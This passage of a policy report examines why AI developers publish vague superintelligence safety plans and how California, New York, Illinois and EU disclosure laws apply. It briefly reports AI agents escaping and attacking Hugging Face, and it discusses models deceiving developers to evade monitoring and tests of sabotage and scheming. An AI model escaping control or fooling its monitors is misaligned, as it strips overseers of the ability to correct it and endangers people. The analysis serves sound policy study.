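The prediction about investors is especially easy to confirm by accident. If a company raises money every six months and any change within a month before or after a round counts as a match, a third of all dates will match.

Different explanations can also apply to different parts of a plan, so the assessments below cover the technical part and the halting rule separately where the evidence allows.

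Another explanation, from Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, is unregulated competition. He says in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to release products before their competitors do, instead of spending a long time making them safe. This is probably true, and it gives every developer more to lose by promising to stop. But it does little to explain why companies in the same race publish such different amounts, or why they leave out details that would not slow them down, such as who can order a halt.

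None of the assessments below deserves high confidence, because outsiders have seen very little of how these companies decide what to publish.

### Anthropic

Avoiding accountability is probably the best explanation for Anthropic's lack of a firm halting rule. When the next thresholds were close, the company dropped its general promise to pause, and Karnofsky has described the pressure those thresholds put on the people judging the risk. No other developer has supplied such direct evidence about its motives.

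The main evidence against this explanation is that Anthropic keeps giving people standards to hold it to. It publishes dated goals, grades its own progress on them, and has now paused releases and delayed training. A company that only wanted to avoid criticism would not have publicly set itself a January 2027 deadline for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic seems willing to stop and to be judged on many things, but unwilling to say beforehand exactly when it would stop.

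Investors may have played a part too. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, the same month it rewrote the RSP. It retired its only public alignment goal in October, the month it made its share filing public. However, Anthropic has raised money so often that the timing is weak evidence, and much of the filing consists of warnings that investors were unlikely to welcome.

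Ignorance explains the missing alignment plan better than either of these, because Anthropic's staff say they do not know how large the risk is or how to reduce it. It may also partly explain the missing halting rule, since Karnofsky doubts he could specify the right conditions for a pause.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's behavior this year fits the accountability explanation less well. In August it said it was delaying its Astra model because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). If OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being held to its own standards, it had reason to redefine "Critical" or to find that Astra fell just short of it, but it announced the result and accepted a delay.

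OpenAI may have felt less need to soften its framework because the framework already gives its leaders so much discretion. They can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews evidence on dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power.

OpenAI shows some signs of legal caution. In May, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices align with new legal requirements and includes risk tiers for loss of control. It kept this separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. A lawyer might well advise a company to separate legal requirements from voluntary practices. But the Preparedness Framework is also public, so the split is not evidence that OpenAI is hiding a fuller plan.

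Ignorance is the best explanation for why OpenAI has not published the technical part of a plan (moderate confidence). Its chief scientist, Pachocki, does not think any lab has solved alignment. But OpenAI has tested its models extensively and could say more about what results would make it stop, which is evidence against this explanation.

The lack of a rule for when to halt is harder to explain. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its top models hurt it competitively, and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. Its November proposal would therefore bind every developer at once. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's statement a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because OpenAI did propose that developers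 demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold, but he is right that the statement does not yet limit anyone.

The statement fits a fear of telling investors that OpenAI might fall behind. It fits a fear of being held to a promise equally well, since OpenAI did pause on its own and was only unwilling to commit to doing so again. OpenAI's behavior after it lists its shares may help show which explanation is right. If investors are the obstacle, a firm halting rule should become easier to publish once the offering is over and the safe harbor applies, whereas listing should make little difference if the obstacle is accountability.

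### Google DeepMind

Google is a good test of the investor explanation because it can pay for most of its AI work from its other businesses' profits. Its two founders also hold about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders would struggle to stop them from publishing a plan. If fear of investors were the main reason for silence, we would expect Google DeepMind to have published more than OpenAI and Anthropic.

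Google DeepMind weakened its promise to put dangerous models on hold, much as Anthropic did, and has no full plan either. A developer can therefore weaken its promise and lack a full plan without investor pressure, though such pressure could still be a factor at the other two companies.

The missing governance details are the most informative part of Google DeepMind's record. FLI could not tell which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind has also removed the names of three councils from its framework. The company could name its councils without having a theory of alignment, so ignorance is a poor explanation for removing the names.

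Avoiding accountability and fear of lawsuits could both explain why Google has not published a plan. But if lawyers were deciding what to publish, they should have objected much more strongly to the safety team's long paper on how advanced AI might cause severe harm than to clear commitments, because a plaintiff could use the paper to argue that Google foresaw an accident. Google published the paper and made its commitments vaguer. Avoiding accountability is therefore the better explanation, but only with low confidence. Some evidence counts against it, because the April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, just as the models were becoming more dangerous.

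Google's size is another possible explanation, because a plan that binds the whole company may be much harder to approve than a research paper. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other companies agreed to stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar statements with the same condition.

Competition for recruits may help explain why these three companies publish more than the rest. They hire from the same small group of researchers, many of whom care about safety. In late 2025, FLI found a large and widening gap between them and the other developers, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). Meta, by contrast, became known that year for recruiting researchers with very large pay offers. But the three leaders also have the most capable models and large safety teams, so they would have more to publish even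 if they weren't competing for recruits.

### Meta and xAI

Meta should have little reason to fear its investors either, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. His view that wide distribution makes AI safer is probably the best explanation for Meta's lack of a plan, though confidence in this is low. Meta still acts on this view. In October it released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it calls the most capable open American model so far (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

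Doubt about the danger would lead a company to say little, but Meta has begun to say more. It did not answer FLI's survey in 2025 but did in 2026, and its safety framework now covers loss of control. A wish to avoid accountability fits about as well. In April 2026, Meta replaced its promise to stop developing critical-risk models. It released the first model from its new superintelligence lab that same month, so the promise had just become more likely to restrict its work.

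More evidence from Meta's staff could help show which explanation fits the company, but FLI criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The lack of public complaints from insiders is therefore less reassuring at Meta than it would be elsewhere.

xAI moved in the opposite direction on the survey. It answered in 2025 but not in 2026, after SpaceX had absorbed it and while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. This is what the investor explanation predicts, since a company about to list has reasons to say less. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for offerings, however, and both replied. xAI had lost many staff by then, so it is also possible that nobody was left whose job it was to fill in the form.

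The best explanation for xAI is that it gave safety planning a low priority while it tried to catch up, encouraged by Musk's dislike of separate safety departments and his belief that people cannot control a superintelligence anyway. Its small safety effort, and its silence when it had little to lose by speaking, could suggest that its leader doubts the danger, but Musk has warned about superhuman AI for more than a decade. The low-priority explanation deserves moderate confidence. The evidence against it is that xAI did publish a risk framework, so somebody there was doing this work.

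### Microsoft's superintelligence team

Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, soon after renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI, which freed it to pursue AGI by itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the team would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that stay within limits and serve people. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring explanation of how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He later said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its makers' control.

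Microsoft had already published a safety framework in February 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the twelve developers that had done so by late 2025. In the framework, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Together with Suleyman's statements, this outlines a rule for halting, but it does not specify which test results would trigger a pause or who would judge them.

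Ignorance is the best-supported explanation for the details missing from what Microsoft has published, mostly because Suleyman has plainly admitted it. Confidence in this explanation should be low, because FLI does not grade Microsoft, which leaves no survey answer to compare with other companies' answers, and because the framework was written before the superintelligence team existed. The evidence against ignorance is that Microsoft published a promise to pause without having a solution to alignment, so it could presumably add the missing details without one too. Microsoft can also fund itself, so investors are an unlikely reason for the omission.

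### Mistral

Mistral is the clearest case of doubt about the danger. Its chief executive, Mensch, has said for years that talk of extreme risk is a distraction, and the company's conduct fits that view. Mistral promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 but did not produce one, even though the promise and the criticism that followed should have made publishing easier than staying silent.

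The cost of staff to write a few dozen pages cannot have stopped Mistral from publishing a framework. METR's list includes Magic, a small coding start-up that has raised far less money than Mistral. It also includes Cohere, Naver and G42, which are well outside the leading group but signed the same commitments and published frameworks.

Mistral did sign the commitments in May 2024, which is evidence against this explanation. Mensch may have thought that signing would require little of Mistral and help its relations with governments, or he may have taken the commitments more seriously then than he does now. His doubts also suit Mistral's business, because it sells models that customers can download and run themselves, and a strict framework might limit what it could release. Sincere doubt and commercial interest fit the public record equally well. Either way, it is reasonable to be moderately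 confident that Mistral's leaders do not think a superintelligence safety plan is worth having.

### The Chinese developers

These comparisons work less well for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, because the Chinese government regulates AI closely and they cannot easily criticize it in public. They may give regulators safety information that outsiders never see. They also have less reason to fear American juries, while a public warning about losing control of AI might cause political trouble at home. FLI says that the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety, and its reviewers called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. Publishing is still possible in China, where AI45Lab, a group at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a framework for managing the risks of frontier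 AI, with thresholds, mitigation and governance. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, and neither has published a framework. But they may not have the same motive, since Z.ai says it has an internal plan and Mistral's chief executive dismisses the need for one.

### Thinking Machines

Start-ups have had less time to write plans, but they have fewer old promises to protect. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, says its mission is to build AI that extends human will and judgment. Unlike some rivals, it does not present itself as a superintelligence company, but it trains large models and expects to approach the frontier.

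Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports tests for strategic deception and sabotage, among other things, which found the model well below frontier models in its ability to cause a loss of control. In a blog post titled *Inkling*, Willison (2026) wrote that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

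Thinking Machines published more afterwards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Staff also trained versions of the model to obey harmful requests, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety training. They concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of models people could already download. For stronger models, the company proposes widening access in stages, starting with a limited group of users and releasing the weights only when the evidence supports it.

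Thinking Machines calls this "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". It admits that it does not yet know what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should pause the process. It says it plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions. It also started a grant program for outside safety research, described in its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026).

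"Not yet" is a believable explanation here (moderate confidence). A company whose model is well behind the frontier can reasonably still be working out its rules, and this one has listed the questions it needs to answer. But it has set no date, and its proposals deal mostly with people misusing a model after release. It has published much less about a model that causes harm while still inside the company. If its models reach the frontier and it still has not published stop conditions, "not yet" will be much less believable.

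### Reflection AI

Reflection AI calls building superintelligence and making it accessible to everyone "the defining project of our time". It argues that openness will keep a few people from capturing the power of superintelligence. Zuckerberg makes a similar case for wide distribution.

Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* says the company has published an Open Safety Framework and a technical report on Beam's safety. The new hire will test models for loss of control and other severe risks, and check that each model meets the company's risk thresholds before release. Mistral, by contrast, has released models for several years without publishing a safety framework.

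Reflection's fundraising allows a small test of the investor explanation. In January 2026, another advertisement, Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), gave the company's mission as building "open superintelligence". Reflection then raised roughly $2.5 billion, according to a timeline by the forecasting company FutureSearch. *Research Program Manager* (2026), which Reflection posted in May after the fundraising, says only that the company makes "intelligence" open and accessible. The company may have decided that investors or business customers would prefer a less alarming word.

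One missing word is weak evidence for that conclusion. Reflection seems to have edited at least one older advertisement after posting it, so the change may have come later than May. Its research page also uses the word "superintelligence". And it is unclear why investors who had already put $2 billion into the company in October 2025 would have started to mind.

Faith in openness is a somewhat better explanation for why Reflection has a framework for its current models but no known plan for superintelligence. A company that thinks the main danger is a few people controlling the technology would see releasing it as most of the solution. Confidence in this explanation should be low, because Reflection tests for loss of control and so evidently does not think openness solves everything.

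### Safe Superintelligence

Several of the usual explanations barely apply to Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI and its Superalignment team. Doubt about the danger, for example, cannot explain why SSI has not published a safety plan. When Sutskever announced the company, he said that "safe" meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

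The pressure to release products cannot explain why SSI has not published a safety plan either. In July 2026, SSI had no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). It has no customers who could claim that a published plan misled them, and its founding statement said its business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. If products, consumer lawsuits and quarterly results kept developers from publishing safety plans, SSI should be the most open company in the industry.

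SSI is one of the most secretive developers. 卜 reports in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, a Chinese article on the company's July deal with the chipmaker Nvidia, that it has almost never disclosed research results. It does not appear to have published a safety framework either. Its founding statement says that it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but does not explain how anyone would know if safety had fallen behind. Sutskever's nuclear comparison is awkward here, because nuclear operators in the United States have to submit detailed safety analyses to a regulator, and much of that material is public.

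Nvidia got access to SSI's "closely guarded research" and invested $5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. An investor who can look inside a company does not need a public document, and a recruit can ask questions at an interview, so SSI can privately reassure everyone it depends on without informing the public.

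The best explanation for SSI's silence on technical matters, with moderate confidence, is that it wants to keep its research from rivals. Its ideas are nearly all it has to sell to investors, so publishing them could hurt it more than publishing would hurt Google. But SSI would also be silent if it had promising capabilities research and no plan for control. What Nvidia saw may have had little to do with safety. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said it would help if people could somehow cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but that he was not sure how to do it.

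Trade secrets do not explain why SSI has not said when it would stop or who could overrule its founder.

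## What disclosure laws make companies publish

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require large AI developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks. These rules make the developers disclose some parts of a superintelligence safety plan, but not several of the most important ones.

In December 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January, is the only one of the three state laws in force. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, but its main duties start later. All three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, developers can show that they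 comply with the binding AI Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025.

### Who the rules cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that trains one is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

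Safe Superintelligence had no revenue as of July, so it falls below the revenue threshold. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a framework, and it would have to publish a report on the model only if it released the model. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That makes sense for most start-ups, but it makes less sense for a company valued at $32 billion whose only planned product is a superintelligence.

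| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |
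| Deadline for disclosing changes | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days, to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Yearly compliance audit by outsiders | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

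The Illinois details come from the version that passed the state Senate, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### What the public sees and what only regulators see

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. They include what thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to serious incidents. The developer must also cover risks from using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. With each new release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

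Companies may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

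The confidential summaries could be the most useful documents for judging a company's readiness for superintelligence, since a developer would probably use such a system internally before releasing it. But the law does not specify what they should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) finds the same gap in the EU code. It suggests that developers disclose, for example, how long their internal models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. It acknowledges that some answers could embarrass a company. Filing the answers confidentially would limit the damage, though a regulator might still object to them.

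The incident rules have a larger gap. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company may have had no duty to report it under this law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The state may therefore learn about a loss of control only after someone has been hurt.

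### Which parts of a plan the laws leave out

The laws cover the technical part of a superintelligence safety plan best. SB 53 counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so a framework must address loss of control. But it only has to cover the developer's frontier models, which the law defines as models that have already been trained. A company therefore does not have to explain how it would control a much more capable system it hopes to build in three years.

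The laws also cover part of the transition to superhuman AI, because a developer must describe its thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. No state law requires a developer to name a point at which it would stop. The developer could probably comply by writing that its senior leaders will consider the evidence and decide.

The laws require almost nothing on governance. A framework must describe how the company makes sure that staff follow it, but the company does not have to say who would direct a superintelligence or who could overrule them. If a company's insiders used an obedient system to seize political power, this may fall outside the definition because the system would not be evading anyone's control. Meta's scenario of people slowly losing the skill to oversee AI would probably fall outside it too, because that would not be a single incident.

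The EU code comes closer to requiring a halting rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to continue developing or release a model only if its risks meet that standard. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. However, each company chooses its own standard, and the full document goes to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

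Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If its largest models are above the EU threshold, however, the code requires it to give a framework to the AI Office. Outsiders who can't see that framework could easily think Mistral doesn't have one.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The state laws could be short-lived, because President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to replace them with a lighter national standard. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement in which it argued that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules. Neither document is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override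 state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

Congress does have that power, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Several bills would use it:

- A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
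- A Senate draft would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the two sponsors of the June draft, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws cover risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

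Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed in November that states should be able to keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a complete federal override of state laws less likely. Broadband Breakfast also reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, so a state may weaken its own law even if nobody overrides it.

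### Why a vague framework is safer

SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to publish a framework. It also penalizes those that fail to comply with their own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

Suppose one developer writes that it will halt training if its monitors catch fewer than 95% of planted acts of sabotage, and another writes that it will take "appropriate measures" if monitoring proves insufficient. If both companies keep training after their monitors catch only 93%, the first has broken its framework and could be fined. The second has probably complied with the law, although its model is just as dangerous and the public knows less about it.

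Under SB 53, a company is not liable for a misleading statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was. An honest company that promised too much is therefore more exposed to liability than one that honestly misjudged a risk.

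One reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's rule against misleading statements makes it safest for companies not to mention catastrophic risk at all. The law's exception for good-faith statements weakens this argument, and so does the fact that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have talked about catastrophe more this year than before.

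The fines are probably too small to frighten a large developer. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion under the AI Act and $1 million per violation in California. The California committee's analysis records a reduction in that state's maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A company's lawyers may worry more about headlines, or about plaintiffs citing an official finding that the company broke its own safety rules.

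The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly remedies vagueness by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. A promise of appropriate measures might not be detailed enough, although no court has had to decide how much detail the law requires.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has dealt with this problem by publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and keeping the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy.

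| | Frontier Compliance Framework | RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53 and other regulation | Voluntary policy and a model for the industry |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Loss of control | Sabotage by AI and loss of control | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Other risks | Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | AI that automates research in key fields, including AI development |

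The legal document covers more kinds of risk than the RSP. Its categories closely match the four in the EU code, which suggests Anthropic wrote it with Europe in mind as well as California. But only the RSP sets thresholds for AI that automates AI research, perhaps the most direct route to superintelligence.

Anthropic says the RSP reflects what it believes best practices should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. This is reasonable, because the law's ten subjects are a poor outline for a policy about where AI is heading, and a company that wants to experiment with ambitious goals may not want each goal to become a legal duty.

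The split also means that Anthropic probably cannot be fined for breaking the RSP, as long as it follows the compliance framework. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic removed the RSP's general promise to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented that change even if the RSP had been the legal document, so Anthropic probably did not split the documents mainly to avoid the law. But any new promise in the RSP now carries less legal risk than it would in a single document.

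It is unclear how far the separation protects Anthropic. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the RSP fairly well. California could therefore argue that both documents bind the company. The rule against misleading statements also covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

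Readers have to compare Anthropic's compliance document with its voluntary one to learn what the company has promised and which promises the state can enforce. But the voluntary document lets the company publish goals that its lawyers might have cut from a compliance document. It could also include a safety plan for superintelligence.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level.

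OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model had High cyber ability and could also work autonomously over long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty since.

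The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. But OpenAI's best defense was that its own text was unclear, so other developers may conclude that they should leave their wording ambiguous too.

Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document for legal requirements, its Frontier Governance Framework. The complaint may have encouraged this, but the EU was also about to gain the power to fine AI developers, which would have been reason enough.

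California's most serious action against an AI developer so far is its November lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 penalties, the same amount as in its older laws on unfair competition and false advertising, which suggests that it is relying mainly on those laws. Writing a vague framework may not protect a company from liability, because the state has other ways to sue.

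### Frameworks since the laws took effect

Most leading developers had frameworks before any law required them, and according to SB 53's findings, publishing them was already common practice. The law mainly stops large developers from withdrawing their frameworks or deciding not to have one.

The laws have not stopped developers from weakening their frameworks. In April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Meta replaced its promise to stop developing critical-risk models. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened that month. These few revisions cannot show the law's effect, especially because the companies' models and competitors were also changing quickly, and no study has yet separated these influences.

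SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it makes a material change to its safety framework. This might reduce the number of unannounced edits, but the company does not have to list what it changed or say whether the new text is weaker. It also has 30 days to publish, which, read literally, would let a developer relax a safeguard and train a model under the new rule before telling the public.

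### Transparency washing

The case for these laws is strongest where companies know about a danger and the public does not. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 study by experts the governor convened, drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which concealed its own evidence of harm for decades. Publishing risk assessments makes such concealment harder. It also lets researchers compare companies and gives employees who see a violation a written standard to cite. SB 53 bans retaliation against these employees only if their work deals with the risk of serious incidents.

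The same report raised the problem of "transparency washing", in which a company discloses a lot to look accountable but reveals little that anyone could use to hold it to account. Disclosures about superintelligence are especially prone to this, because a company can publish a framework that describes its tests and committees in great detail without saying what it would do if its next model were too dangerous to train. Readers might mistake such a framework for a plan, and OpenAI and Meta seem to encourage this in their answers to FLI's survey.

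A useful disclosure would help an outsider notice that the company was failing on safety. A numerical threshold would do this, but a statement that the company "regularly reviews" its safeguards would not, unless someone independent could look at the reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, makes a similar criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It says SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check whether they keep them, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

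Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check whether it has complied with the law's framework rules. The developer must let the auditor see the unredacted documents and cannot make payment depend on the result. It must also publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

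*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement and then dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that effort, which is modest evidence that neither company is trying to avoid every form of accountability.

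The audits will make it riskier to publish a framework and ignore it, but they could also strengthen the incentive to be vague, since an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with what it wrote. They may help with the missing governance details, because the auditor must assess whether the company has designated senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do so. The public could then learn whether anyone at a developer has real authority over safety, even if the developer has never disclosed this.

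New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. Its new AI office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to make developers publish the conditions under which they would stop, but a developer might argue in court that the legislature never meant to give it so much authority.

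## Other ways to change the incentives

A law that requires a safety plan can still result in a vague one, because companies still have their reasons for saying little. Other reforms would address those reasons by reducing the disadvantages of candor or increasing those of silence. Developers are probably silent for different reasons, so a reform that leads one developer to publish may not affect another.

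### A safe harbor for candid plans

Lawmakers could address developers' fear of lawsuits with a safe harbor that prevents plaintiffs from using a safety document against a developer that wrote it in good faith. A developer could then publish an honest estimate of the chance of losing control, or a list of problems it has not solved.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) recommends something similar. It draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI. Participants asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a dangerous scenario before anyone had a fix for it. They thought that without protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress the information. The workshop dealt with misuse and some kinds of loss of control, not with company plans, and the report leaves open how to design a safe harbor. But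 a superintelligence safety plan would largely describe dangers that nobody can fix yet, so the argument applies well to such plans too.

In the disclosure model, the percentage of companies that stay silent is twice the cost of publishing. If a safe harbor cut the cost from 30 to 10, the silent share would fall from 60% to 20%. A cut that large assumes lawsuits account for at least 20 of the 30, because a safe harbor doesn't reduce the cost of criticism or of helping rivals. If lawsuits accounted for only 5, the cost would fall to 25 and half of all companies would still stay silent.

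The effect also depends on the audience, because more companies stay silent if some people assume that a silent company has an average plan:

| Who reads silence as bad news | Silent share at a cost of 30 | Silent share at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 20% |
| Half the audience | 73% | 47% |
| Nobody | 80% | 60% |

If the audience ignores silence, 60% of companies stay silent even after the reform, the same share as with a skeptical audience and no reform.

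A safe harbor will not get a company to publish a safety plan if it has none because its leaders see no danger in superintelligence. If 40% of companies are in this position, at least that share will publish no plan even when doing so carries no risk. Mistral would probably be one of them.

Legal protection has led companies to disclose more in the past. After Congress protected forecasts in 1995, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 technology and drug companies and found that significantly more of them issued earnings or sales forecasts in the following year. But investors can check a sales forecast within months, and they can't check a plan for superintelligence that quickly.

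A closer precedent dates from 1998, when Congress worried that companies would not discuss whether their computers could handle the year 2000. It barred plaintiffs in most civil suits from using a statement that a company had labelled a "readiness disclosure" to prove that the statement was true. It is hard to tell how much more candid this made companies, because regulators were also pressing them to disclose.

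However, a broad safe harbor might have prevented the Raine family's lawyers from using OpenAI's published guidelines as evidence, which they relied on heavily. A narrower one could cover estimates and admissions but not promises. The imaginary developer from earlier could then publish its 5% estimate safely, but would still be liable if it secretly dropped the night shift.

Even a narrow version might meet resistance. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

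### Filing the plan with a regulator

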